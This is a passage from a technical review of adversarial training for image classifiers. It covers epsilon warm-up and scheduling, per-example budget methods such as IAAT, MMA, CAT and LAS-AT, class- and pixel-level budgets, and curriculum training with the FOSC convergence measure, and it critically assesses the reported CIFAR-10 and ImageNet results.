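With a ResNet-18, OA-AT reached 50.88% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 49.87% for AWP, at nearly the same clean accuracy. With a WRN-34-10, it reached 58.04%, compared with 56.17% for AWP. At 16/255, Addepalli and colleagues mainly used gradient-free attacks, which rarely change what a person sees in the image. OA-AT led by 4.4 points under these attacks on the WRN-34-10. It also led under AutoAttack at 16/255.

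Their experiments with parts of the method removed show how much each part contributes. The figures are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Version | Clean | GAMA, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP at a fixed 8/255 | 80.47 | 50.06 | 19.66 | 28.51 |
| OA-AT | 80.24 | 51.40 | 22.73 | 31.16 |
| OA-AT without mixed targets or LPIPS | 77.16 | 50.49 | 24.93 | 32.01 |
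| The same, at a fixed 16/255 | 71.64 | 47.59 | 25.91 | 31.75 |

Repeated runs of OA-AT varied by less than 0.2 points. Raising the budget gradually adds 5.5 points of clean accuracy and 2.9 points of robustness at 8/255, but lowers accuracy under GAMA at 16/255 by one point. The mixed targets and LPIPS together add 3.1 points of clean accuracy and 0.9 points of robustness at 8/255, but lower accuracy at 16/255 under both attacks. One of those attacks is Square, which Addepalli and colleagues recommend because it preserves what a person sees. So the gradual increase contributes more than the perceptual parts, which seem to work largely by making training gentler.

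The schedule also makes training gentler, since the average budget over the whole run is about 8.5/255, close to the usual setting. Even so, the scheduled network without the perceptual parts is five points more robust under GAMA at 16/255 than a network trained with AWP at a fixed 8/255, and no less robust at 8/255.

### Raising the budget when training from scratch

Raising the budget during training could also help when the final budget is the usual 8/255. *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024) argues that 8/255 is too large in the first epochs, when the network cannot resist even the weakest perturbation, and may distort the decision boundaries unnecessarily.

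Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. They raised ε linearly from zero to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 of 110 epochs:

| Warm-up | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| 10 epochs | 82.64 | 53.65 | 48.44 |
| 15 epochs | 82.75 | 53.27 | 48.17 |
| 20 epochs | 82.78 | 53.62 | 48.48 |

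The largest difference under AutoAttack is a loss of 0.34 points, and the results show no steady trend as the warm-up gets longer. Pang and colleagues don't report the spread across runs, but differences this small are probably noise. Even after the longest warm-up, the network trains for another 80 epochs at the full budget before the first cut in the learning rate, which is ample time for any early advantage to disappear.

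Liu and colleagues found slightly more benefit. With a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255, a linear warm-up raised accuracy under APGD on the DLR loss from 43.40% to 44.55%, with a spread of about 0.2 points. With VGG, an older convolutional network, robustness under the same attack hardly changed, but clean accuracy rose by 4.7 points. Liu and colleagues measured these results at the end of 200 epochs, whereas Pang and colleagues picked the best checkpoint, so the schedule may have reduced the damage from late training rather than raised peak accuracy.

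Liu and colleagues also reset the learning rate and the budget twice during training, saved a network before each reset and at the end, and combined the three networks' predictions. This raised the ResNet-18's accuracy to about 49%, but nearly all of the gain came from combining networks, since the combination reached 49.02% even with a constant budget, compared with 49.32% with the linear schedule.

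Warm-up helps more when the budget makes training harder. On MNIST with ε = 0.4, it cut the error under Square Attack from 19.6% to about 17% and allowed a wider range of learning rates. Its effect also depends on the architecture. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* includes an ε warm-up among the changes that improved vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to relate them.

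### Epsilon-Scheduling for ordinary pretrained networks

Many practitioners fine-tune a network that someone else has trained on a large dataset. Most public networks of this kind have had no adversarial training. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) used adversarial training to fine-tune each of six such networks on five smaller datasets.

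With a fixed budget, the networks were slow to learn the new task. Ordinary fine-tuning raises validation accuracy from the first epoch, but when Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned a Swin transformer at 4/255 for 50 epochs, its clean validation accuracy first passed 5% at about epoch 10 on Caltech256 (everyday objects), about epoch 25 on Stanford Cars, and after epoch 30 on FGVC-Aircraft. They call this *delayed task adaptation*. Longer delays were associated with lower final accuracy (correlation above 0.9).

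Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, is a schedule with two turning points, T₁ and T₂:

$$\varepsilon(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T_1 \\ \varepsilon_{\text{target}}\,\dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1 \le t < T_2 \\ \varepsilon_{\text{target}} & t \ge T_2 \end{cases}$$

They set T₁ to epoch 12, by which time ordinary fine-tuning had nearly finished learning even the hardest task. T₂ is epoch 37, roughly the average end of the delay under a fixed budget. The table gives clean and robust accuracy in per cent, averaged over the six networks. The robust figures come from a 10-step APGD attack at the target budget:

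| Dataset | Fixed, 4/255 | Scheduled, 4/255 | Fixed, 8/255 | Scheduled, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 6.4 / 3.5 | 69.2 / 29.8 | 2.6 / 1.8 | 64.8 / 20.5 |
| Caltech256 | 65.4 / 43.0 | 81.0 / 48.9 | 50.4 / 25.7 | 75.5 / 33.6 |
| Cars | 25.7 / 14.2 | 82.4 / 45.3 | 4.7 / 2.5 | 77.3 / 28.5 |
| Birds | 47.2 / 23.6 | 77.4 / 34.6 | 19.5 / 5.3 | 70.2 / 17.4 |
| Dogs | 46.0 / 18.8 | 70.8 / 21.5 | 20.0 / 5.7 | 59.0 / 8.6 |

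These gains are far too large to be noise. Ngnawé and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and weight decay for the fixed budget and reused them for the schedule, which favours the baseline. They ran AutoAttack only on the Swin networks for Aircraft and Cars, where it lowered the scheduled networks' robust accuracy by about a point or less, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain those results.

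The schedule always raised clean accuracy, but at 4/255 the fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy in nine of the 30 combinations of network and dataset. Ngnawé and colleagues therefore emphasize *expected robustness*, the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target, which the schedule raised in every case. On Dogs at 4/255, for example, the schedule lowered the robust accuracy of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, from 31.6% to 26.3% but raised its expected robustness from 50.6% to 53.2%. The measure suits settings where attack strength varies, but an attacker who always used the whole budget would succeed more often against the ConvNeXt trained with the schedule.

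### Why the schedule matters more in fine-tuning

Pretrained weights already contain useful features, and a strong attack in the first epochs can destroy them before the network has adapted to the task. The small datasets and short training leave little chance to relearn them. A network with random weights has no such features to lose. Results for different turning points, with Swin on Cars at 4/255, support this explanation:

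| T₁ | T₂ | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (fixed budget) | 60.2 | 31.9 |
| 0 | 12 | 67.7 | 40.2 |
| 0 | 50 | 82.3 | 40.3 |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1 | 48.6 |
| 12 | 12 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 37 | 84.7 | 43.2 |

A plain 12-epoch warm-up adds eight points of robust accuracy here, although similar warm-ups made no difference for Pang and colleagues. The gradual rise is essential, because jumping suddenly to the full budget after twelve epochs of ordinary fine-tuning ruins the network, even though it has already learned the task. In the same table, raising the budget from epoch 5 to epoch 25 gives 5.4 points more robust accuracy but 3.6 points less clean accuracy than the published setting.

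Adversarially pretrained networks gain much less from the schedule. For a robust Swin on Aircraft at 4/255, it raised clean accuracy from 74.0% to 77.2% but lowered robust accuracy from 56.5% to 49.9%. The ordinary Swin reached only 32.0% robust accuracy with the schedule, so when a robust pretrained network is available, it is better to start from it and keep the budget fixed.

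## A separate budget for each training example

Giving every image the same ε ignores how far each one lies from the decision boundary. A model may easily withstand perturbations of a given size on a clear image but find them impossible to defend against on an ambiguous one. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, show a CIFAR-10 image of a bird that changes of 8/255 can make look something like a deer. A clear picture of a deer could withstand much larger changes.

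In *CAT*, Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with two classes of points that a straight line separates with a margin of 1.75 on each side. Adversarial training with ε = 1 finds almost the best line. With ε = 4, no line can protect every point, so training leaves some unprotected and places the line badly. They also trained VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 0.01 and 0.03 (on a 0–1 scale) and attacked both at 0.01. Both networks classified over 99% of the attacked training images correctly, but accuracy on attacked test images was 69.79% for the smaller budget and 66.04% for the larger.

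A separate budget for each image could avoid both problems, but its distance to the decision boundary is unknown and changes as the network learns. The methods below differ mainly in how they estimate that distance.

### Instance Adaptive Adversarial Training

Instance Adaptive Adversarial Training (IAAT), from Balaji and colleagues, stores a budget for each image and adjusts it once per epoch. Training begins with five or ten epochs at 8/255 for every image, because attacks on an untrained network nearly always succeed and would shrink all the budgets. After that, an image with a stored budget of ε levels (on the 0–255 scale) goes through these steps:

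1. Attack it with a budget of ε + 1.9. If the attack fails, the target is ε + 1.9.
2. If the attack succeeds, try again with ε. If this attack fails, the target is ε.
3. If both attacks succeed, the target is ε − 1.9.
4. Move the stored budget a tenth of the way to the target, attack the image with the new budget and train on the result.

A budget can therefore change by at most 0.19 levels per epoch. Suppose the nearest error lies 7.5 levels from a picture of a bird and 10.2 levels from a picture of a deer, and that the attack always finds an error within its budget. If the network did not change, the budgets would develop like this:

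| Epoch after warm-up | Bird: attacks | Bird: new ε | Deer: attacks | Deer: new ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 8.00 | | 8.00 |
| 1 | 9.90 and 8.00 succeed | 7.81 | 9.90 fails | 8.19 |
| 2 | 9.71 and 7.81 succeed | 7.62 | 10.09 fails | 8.38 |
| 3 | 9.52 and 7.62 succeed | 7.43 | 10.28 succeeds, 8.38 fails | 8.38 |
| 4 | 9.33 succeeds, 7.43 fails | 7.43 | 10.28 succeeds, 8.38 fails | 8.38 |

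A budget grows only while the attack at ε + 1.9 fails, so the bird's budget stops growing just inside the boundary and the deer's stops 1.8 levels short of it. In real training, the boundary keeps moving. The average budget in one of Balaji and colleagues' runs rose to about 11 levels. The images with the smallest budgets were often ones that people would also find ambiguous.

The search runs one or two attacks per image in addition to the one used for training. If the network misclassifies the unaltered image, IAAT trains on that image without an attack.

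Balaji and colleagues compared IAAT with PGD training at a fixed 8/255. The robust figures are accuracies under a 1,000-step PGD attack with two random starts, in per cent:

| Dataset and network | Clean, fixed ε | Clean, IAAT | Robust, fixed ε | Robust, IAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20 | 87.26 | 42.36 | 41.16 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | 86.85 | 91.34 | 44.84 | 46.54 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11 | 63.90 | 19.91 | 17.11 |
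| CIFAR-100, WRN-32-10 | 59.58 | 68.80 | 25.49 | 24.36 |

Clean accuracy rises by four to nine points, while robust accuracy falls in three of the four cases. A smaller fixed budget would also trade robustness for clean accuracy, so Balaji and colleagues trained networks at every whole-number budget from 1/255 to 8/255. IAAT did better than the resulting trade-off curve, which is stronger evidence for the method than the comparison with 8/255 alone.

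Compared with an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained at a fixed 16/255, IAAT raised clean accuracy from 50.99% to 62.71% and accuracy at 8/255 from 49.11% to 54.63%. But it lowered accuracy at 16/255 from 35.82% to 22.72%. These attacks were targeted at a randomly chosen wrong class, which makes them easier to resist than attacks that count any wrong class as a success.

AutoAttack appeared the year after Balaji and colleagues' work, and no AutoAttack result for their networks seems to have been published. Their 1,000-step test rules out too few attack steps as a cause of overestimated robustness, but not a poor choice of loss. The robustness gain on the CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet is the least certain result, because accuracy under attacks transferred from a separately trained copy fell from 62.77% to 58.20%.

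### Max-Margin Adversarial training

Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training tries to increase each image's distance to the boundary directly. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, call this distance the margin and define it as the length of the shortest change that causes an error:

$$d_\theta(x,y) = \min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{j\neq y} z_j(x+\delta) \ge z_y(x+\delta)$$

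Training then minimizes

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{correct}} \max\big(0,\; d_{\max} - d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\big) \;+\; c \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{wrong}} \mathrm{CE}(x_j,y_j)$$

The first sum pushes the boundary away from each correctly classified image until the distance reaches d_max. The second is the ordinary loss, weighted by c, on images that the network misclassifies even without an attack.

The distance d has no simple formula in a neural network, but training can still increase it. Consider changes along a single line. Let L(δ, θ) be the CW loss after a change of length δ, so that L = 0 at the boundary, where δ = d. If the weights change slightly, d has to change so that L stays at zero. Differentiating L(d, θ) = 0 gives

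$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial \theta} = -\,\frac{\partial L/\partial\theta}{\partial L/\partial\delta}$$

The denominator is positive because L is rising as it crosses zero. An update that lowers L at the current boundary point therefore increases d. After the update, the network classifies that point correctly, so the nearest error on the line must be further out.

This argument holds only at the boundary. When a fixed ε is larger than d, training lowers the loss at a point beyond the boundary, and the boundary may stay where it was or move closer to the image. Ding and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 budgets by measuring the distance to the boundary for 500 training images. After PGD training at a fixed ε of 2.5, 37.8% of the images were still within 0.05 of the boundary, compared with 20.4% after MMA training with d_max = 3.0.

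To find the boundary, MMA runs PGD and then a line search:

1. Run PGD with the budget stored for the image, which is the distance found the last time.
2. If the label flips, the boundary lies between the original image and the altered one. If it doesn't, extend the change in the same direction up to a maximum length.
3. Bisect: test the midpoint of the interval, keep the half that contains the crossing, and repeat.
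4. Store the distance and, if it is below d_max, train on the image at the crossing.

For example, if PGD flips the label at 8 levels, the search tries 4. If the label is still correct at 4, the search tries 6, and so on. The search follows only the direction that PGD found, so a smaller change in another direction may also cause an error.

The gradients of L were unstable, so the line search uses a smoothed version in which every wrong class contributes. The smoothed loss reaches zero when the correct class's probability falls to one half, which usually happens slightly inside the true boundary.

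Ding and colleagues tested each CIFAR-10 network with 320 PGD attacks per image, ten from random starts on the network itself and the rest transferred from 31 other networks. An image counted as correct only if it survived all of them. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 85.14 | 67.73 | 46.47 | 12.33 | 1.56 |
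| PGD, ε = 16/255 | 68.86 | 57.99 | 46.09 | 22.73 | 7.01 |
| MMA, d_max = 12/255 | 88.59 | 67.96 | 43.42 | 11.45 | 1.43 |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.36 | 64.82 | 47.18 | 18.91 | 4.77 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 70.96 | 52.92 | 18.23 | 3.57 |

MMA is much less sensitive to its main setting, d_max, than PGD training is to its fixed budget. With a d_max of 32/255, MMA still reaches 84.36% clean accuracy, while PGD training with a budget of 24/255 failed, reaching only 10.90%. At the usual test budget, though, MMA beats PGD training by only 0.7 points and trails TRADES by almost six.

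AutoAttack removes that small lead. Croce and Hein measured 41.44% for the network with d_max = 32/255, which is 5.7 points below the original figure and also below the 44.04% of Mądry's network. The original test seems to have been weak against MMA in particular, since it brought TRADES down to 52.92%, about the same as AutoAttack did.

The likely reason is a flat loss. When Ding and colleagues trained only on the boundary images, the loss barely changed between an original image and its attacked version, and PGD had trouble finding the boundary. They added the ordinary loss on unaltered images, with a weight of one third, to make the loss steeper. The size of the later drop suggests that this did not fully fix the problem. A check with a gradient-free attack had found nothing that PGD missed, but it covered only 100 test images.

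### Customized Adversarial Training

Cheng and colleagues' Customized Adversarial Training (CAT) sets budgets with less computation. Every image starts with a budget of zero. At each update, the attack uses the image's stored budget plus 0.005 (about 1.3/255), and CAT stores this larger budget only if the attack fails. The model trains on the same altered image, so the search needs no extra attack. CAT caps budgets at the usual 8/255, so images near the decision boundary can get a smaller budget than usual, but distant images never get a larger one.

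CAT also softens the label as the budget grows, on the reasoning that a network should be less certain about an image that has moved towards another class:

$$\tilde y_i = (1 - 10\,\varepsilon_i)\,y_i + 10\,\varepsilon_i\,u$$

Here y_i is the usual label, with all its weight on the correct class, and u is a set of random class weights that add up to one. At the full budget of 8/255, 31% of the label's weight is random.

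Cheng and colleagues reported far higher robustness than any earlier method they listed. One version attacks and trains with cross-entropy, and the other adds the CW loss. These are the CIFAR-10 results for a Wide ResNet at 8/255, in per cent:

| Version | Clean | PGD-20 | CW-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.48 | 73.38 | 61.88 |
| Cross-entropy plus CW loss | 89.61 | 73.16 | 71.67 |

The paper's introduction combines the best clean accuracy with the best CW result, but they belong to different networks.

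These scores are hard to believe. The first network loses 11.5 points when the attack switches from cross-entropy to the CW loss, which suggests that its cross-entropy gradients are a poor guide for PGD. The second does well under the CW loss, but it was trained on that loss, and Gowal and colleagues' margin-trained network also looked strongest under its own training loss. The accuracy curves also nearly flatten as the test budget grows towards 0.07, or 18/255, which is close to one of the warning signs Athalye and colleagues list.

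The softened labels probably cause much of the effect. In an ablation on VGG-16, neither individual budgets nor softened labels improved robust accuracy much alone, but combining them produced a large gain. Softened labels train the network to keep its confidence near a set level throughout the perturbation ball, which can leave the cross-entropy with little gradient for PGD to follow. Feature scattering also relied on heavy label smoothing, and its scores also fell when the test attack used a different loss.

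Cheng and colleagues defended their result by raising the number of PGD steps to 500, which lowered accuracy by about two points, and by transferring attacks from ordinarily trained networks. More steps with the same loss don't strengthen an attack when the gradients are misleading, and attacks made on an ordinary network are usually weak against an adversarially trained one. The paper appeared a month before AutoAttack, and its networks seem to have no published AutoAttack score. Until they do, the 73% figure is not good evidence for individual budgets.

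### LAS-AT: a second network chooses the attack

*LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaces hand-written rules with a second neural network. This strategy network, a ResNet-18, takes each training image as input and outputs a budget of 3 to 15 levels, a step size of 1 to 6 levels and a step count of 3 to 15. PGD then attacks the image with those settings, and the classifier trains on the result.

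A reward for high loss alone would favour the most damaging attack, which need not be the most useful one for training. Jia and colleagues therefore also measure what the classifier learns from it. Let w be the classifier's weights and w′ its weights after one trial update on the altered image x_adv. The reward is

$$R = L(x_{\text{adv}};\, w) \;-\; 2\,L(x'_{\text{adv}};\, w') \;-\; 4\,L(x;\, w')$$

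where x′_adv comes from a standard ten-step attack at 8/255 on the updated classifier. The first term rewards a damaging attack, the second rewards robustness after the update, and the third rewards accuracy on the unaltered image.

Gradients can't pass through a choice such as the number of steps, so the strategy network learns by REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm. REINFORCE samples settings at random and makes those that led to high rewards more likely. Training a ResNet-18 took 365 minutes with the preferred schedule, which updates the strategy network only occasionally, compared with 261 minutes for ordinary PGD training.

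Jia and colleagues did test with AutoAttack. The table gives results for a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Base method | Clean, original | Clean, LAS-AT | AutoAttack, original | AutoAttack, LAS-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.17 | 86.23 | 51.69 | 53.58 |
| TRADES | 85.72 | 85.24 | 53.40 | 54.15 |
| AWP | 85.57 | 87.74 | 53.90 | 55.52 |

The gains of 0.8 to 1.9 points hold under a strong attack, and the gains on CIFAR-100 are 1.2 to 2.2 points. But they are no larger than the differences between training set-ups. Addepalli and colleagues' plain AWP baseline reached 56.17% with the same architecture, more than AWP with LAS-AT reached here.

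It is also unclear how much choosing a budget for each image contributes. Early in training the strategy network picked budgets from the whole range, and by the end it mostly picked a few large ones. Gowal and colleagues found that a larger budget for every image can by itself add about a point of robust accuracy, and raising the budget gradually can help too. A control run that drew budgets from the same changing distribution but assigned them to images at random would separate the effect of choosing per image from these other effects. Jia and colleagues did find that LAS-AT did better than random search and two automatic search methods over the same ranges. The extra reward terms added little, raising a ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy from 49.06% with the first term alone to 49.89% with all three.

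### Budgets by class

In long-tailed data a few common classes supply most of the images. The network then tends to place its boundary too close to the rare classes, and attacks push rare-class images across it. RobustLT, from Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, gives rare classes a larger budget to push the boundary back. If the most common class has K_y times as many images as class y, the budget for class y is

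$$\varepsilon_y = (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon + \alpha\,\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{\ln K_y}}{\text{average of }\sqrt{\ln K}\text{ over all images}}$$

The average budget over all images stays at ε, and α controls how unequal the budgets are. Suppose ten classes shrink in size by a constant factor from one to the next, with the largest 50 times the size of the smallest. With ε = 8/255 and α = 0.3, the largest class gets a budget of 5.6/255 and the smallest about 12.9/255. The square root comes from an analysis of a linear classifier with two classes, so it is only a guide for deep networks.

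On a long-tailed CIFAR-10 with the same 50-to-1 ratio, RobustLT raised AutoAttack accuracy from 26.15% to 27.49% for PGD training, and from 34.57% to 37.49% for a method that also corrects the loss for class frequency. With AWP, accuracy went from 27.50% to 27.59%, a change well within the spread between runs. RobustLT also raises all the budgets gradually from zero, so these gains don't come from the class budgets alone. In a separate sensitivity test, a moderate α improved robust accuracy, but a very large one reduced it.

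An older method, CFA, does the reverse and gives larger budgets to classes that are already robust. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Min and colleagues, 2026) compares CFA and RobustLT on long-tailed CIFAR-10 with a ResNet. Robust accuracy was 26.28% with PGD training, 29.76% with CFA and 30.88% with RobustLT. The gap between CFA and RobustLT was wider on the less common classes, at 16.31% for CFA and 18.60% for RobustLT. These results suggest that giving rare classes larger budgets works better, but CFA also adjusts how strongly training enforces robustness in each class, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the budgets.

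### Budgets by pixel

*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PART, which varies the budget within an image. PART uses Grad-CAM to find the regions that contribute most to a class score. Pixels in those regions keep a budget of 8/255, and the rest get 7/255. The first 20 of 80 epochs use the full budget everywhere, because Grad-CAM maps from an untrained network are unreliable.

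With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, PART raised the clean accuracy of PGD training from 82.58% to 83.42%, while AutoAttack accuracy hardly changed (41.63% to 41.74%). With TRADES, clean accuracy rose from 78.16% to 79.36% and AutoAttack accuracy from 45.05% to 45.97%. The TRADES gains are several times the spread over three runs. The ranking also held under an attack designed to counter PART by concentrating larger changes on the regions the network relied on.

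However, the baselines are low. Pang and colleagues got 48.51% under AutoAttack from a ResNet-18 with PGD training. PART also lowers the average budget, which tends to raise clean accuracy whichever pixels get the smaller budget. A comparison with a uniform budget between 7/255 and 8/255, or with the same number of randomly chosen pixels at 7/255, would show whether the Grad-CAM map matters. A preliminary experiment kept the total budget constant, giving one quarter of every image 6/255 and the rest 12/255. Clean accuracy was 1.2 points higher and accuracy under PGD-20 was 0.9 points higher when the 6/255 quarter was the upper left rather than the lower right. Location can therefore matter, at least when the budgets differ by a factor of two.

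## Curricula that strengthen the attack as training proceeds

A curriculum trains the network on weak attacks first and strong ones later, whereas a per-image budget adapts the attack to each image. Curricula come from ordinary machine learning, where starting with easy examples can speed up training and sometimes improves the final model. The simplest adversarial version increases ε linearly early in training. The schemes in this section instead keep ε fixed and change how far the attack's search goes.

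### Adding steps when progress stalls

Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, used the number of PGD steps as the measure of difficulty. Their attack starts at the original image and takes k steps of size ε/k. More steps therefore follow the curve of the loss more closely but never move a pixel further than ε in total. Training proceeds in lessons:

1. In lesson 0, the network trains on unaltered images. In lesson l, it trains on attacks with l steps.
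2. After each epoch, attacks of every strength from 0 to l steps run on held-out images. The score is the share of images that the network classifies correctly every time.
3. When the score has not risen for ten epochs, training goes back to the weights with the best score and starts lesson l + 1.
4. Training ends after lesson 7 on CIFAR-10 and lesson 10 on SVHN.

The curriculum therefore strengthens the attack when accuracy plateaus, not when it reaches a fixed level. *Ignition Phase* (2025) criticizes the extra computation this requires. With eight lessons on CIFAR-10, training can discard up to 80 epochs of updates.

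The network also forgot earlier lessons. After lesson 7 on SVHN, a ResNet-50 classified nearly all images correctly under a six-step attack, but after lesson 9 it classified fewer than 10% correctly. Each lesson has its own step length and the starting point never varies, so the network may have fitted the narrow set of changes that each attack produces. To prevent forgetting, Cai and colleagues filled each batch in lesson l with equal shares of images attacked with 0, 1, …, l steps. They also rounded every pixel of the test images to one of 16 values (four bits).

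They counted an image as correct only if it survived PGD with up to 100 steps, an iterative CW attack and attacks transferred from other networks. On CIFAR-10, a DenseNet-161 reached 69.27%, compared with 46.18% for their version of Mądry's method. The results for a ResNet-50 show where the gain came from (robust accuracy in per cent):

| Training | Without rounding | With rounding |
|---|---|---|
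| Plain PGD training | 45.39 | 46.27 |
| Curriculum | 41.09 | 62.78 |
| Mixed strengths, no curriculum | 38.69 | 39.90 |
| Curriculum and mixed strengths | 2.85 | 65.93 |

Without rounding, the curriculum alone lowers robust accuracy by four points, and adding mixed attack strengths reduces it to almost zero. The network trained with both scored 73.36% under attacks of up to seven steps, so it had learned to resist little beyond the attacks used in training. Rounding raises its robust accuracy by 63 points, even though rounding happens only at test time and leaves the weights unchanged.

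With a budget of eight levels, a pixel can reach at most two of the 16 rounded values, which limits the attacker. But rounding also has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack fails unless it replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation. Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2020) later found in *SAT* that the scheme masks gradients, and left it out of their AutoAttack comparison. No AutoAttack result for it seems to have been published, so the 69% is not good evidence for the curriculum.

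Cai and colleagues noticed robust overfitting two years before Rice and colleagues described it in detail. When Cai and colleagues used plain PGD training, robust accuracy on test images peaked at about 45% and then fell, while robust accuracy on training images kept rising. They blamed the use of strong attacks from the start of training.

### Measuring how nearly the attack has converged

The number of steps is an unreliable measure of an attack's strength, because extra steps can overshoot a maximum. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) instead proposed the First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC), which estimates how much further the attack could raise the loss.

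Let δ be the current change to the image and g the gradient of the loss at that point. Moving from δ to a nearby δ′ changes the loss by about g·(δ′ − δ). FOSC is the largest gain that this linear estimate allows anywhere in the ball:

$$c = \max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} g\cdot(\delta'-\delta)$$

The ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so the best δ′ moves every pixel to the edge that its gradient points towards. Pixel i then contributes ε|g_i| to g·δ′, which gives

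$$c = \sum_i \big(\varepsilon|g_i| - g_i\delta_i\big) = \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - g\cdot\delta$$

No term is negative, because |δ_i| is at most ε. The sum is zero only if every pixel either has a zero gradient or is already perturbed by the full ε in the direction of its gradient. In that case, no allowed change raises the loss to first order. The loss may still be higher elsewhere in the ball, or curve upwards from a point where the gradient is zero.

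For example, take two pixels with a budget of eight levels and steps of two. Suppose the gradient stays at 0.03 per level for the first pixel and −0.01 for the second:

| Step | δ | First pixel | Second pixel | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (4, −2) | 0.24 − 0.12 = 0.12 | 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 1 | (6, −4) | 0.24 − 0.18 = 0.06 | 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 2 | (8, −6) | 0.24 − 0.24 = 0 | 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.02 | 0.02 |
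| 3 | (8, −8) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a real network the gradient changes at each step, so c can also rise.

Wang and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 test images with PGD-10 and sorted the attacked images into 20 groups by c. The groups with lower c had lower accuracy and higher loss. The team also trained networks with different attack step sizes. The loss on the training attacks had almost the same distribution for all the networks, but c was closer to zero in the more robust ones.

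However, c depends on the size of the gradient, which shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the correct class. If the network classifies an image very confidently, c can be near zero before the attack has made any progress. A network that masks its gradients would also make a failed attack look fully converged.

### Weak attacks early and strong attacks late

During ordinary PGD training for 120 epochs, the attacks at epoch 10 had much lower c than those at epochs 60 and 100. Wang and colleagues thought this indicated that the network was overfitting to strong attacks early on. To test the idea, they used FGSM for the first 20 epochs and PGD for the rest. The final network was more robust, and the share of late-training attacks with c below 0.1 rose from under 30% to over 35%.

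Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020) likewise found in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* that ordinary training can replace the first phase of adversarial training. Both results suggest that strong early attacks are unnecessary. Wang and colleagues also conclude that strong attacks are essential late in training, but they report no run that switched to weak attacks at the end.

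Their method, dynamic adversarial training, gives each epoch t a threshold:

$$c_t = \max\Big(c_{\max} - \frac{t}{T'}\,c_{\max},\; 0\Big)$$

On CIFAR-10, c_max is 0.5 and T′ is 100, out of 120 epochs. PGD stops on an image once its c falls below the threshold, or after ten steps. In the two-pixel example, the threshold at epoch 50 is 0.25, so the attack stops after one step. At epoch 90 it is 0.05, and the attack takes two. (The published pseudocode has the stopping inequality the wrong way round, but the text describes it correctly.)

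*DAC-LoRA* (2025) reuses this threshold when adapting a model to a new task from a few examples. It runs the weakest attack first, then a stronger one if c is still above the threshold.

### The convergence theorem

Wang and colleagues prove that training converges under three assumptions:

- the gradients of the loss change at a limited rate as the weights or pixels change;
- within each image's ball, the loss is strongly concave in the pixels, meaning that it curves downwards in every direction at a rate of at least μ;
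- the random choice of batches adds at most a variance of σ² to the gradient.

If every attack reaches a c of at most c̄, then with a suitable learning rate, T updates give

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla F(\theta_t)\|_2^2 \;\le\; 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{C\Delta}{T}} + \frac{2A^2\bar c}{\mu}$$

F is the true worst-case training loss, and Δ is its initial value minus its minimum. A bounds how fast the gradient for the weights changes with the pixels, and C combines A with similar constants. The first term shrinks as training continues, and the second comes from the attack's error. Under strong concavity, the altered image is within √(c̄/μ) of the true maximum, so the gradient for the weights is off by at most A√(c̄/μ).

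Strong concavity would allow only one maximum in each ball, but Mądry and colleagues found many. The theorem also doesn't justify starting with weak attacks, since a larger c̄ only loosens the bound. It concerns how closely training approaches a stationary point of the training loss and doesn't cover accuracy on new images.

### Reported gains

Wang and colleagues compared their method with plain PGD training and with Cai's rising number of steps. The figures are CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent:

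| Network | Training | Clean | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-layer network | Plain PGD | 66.31 | 40.02 | 36.33 |
| 8-layer network | Rising steps | 72.40 | 40.12 | 35.77 |
| 8-layer network | Dynamic | 72.17 | 42.40 | 37.26 |
| Wide ResNet | Plain PGD (Mądry) | 87.3 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
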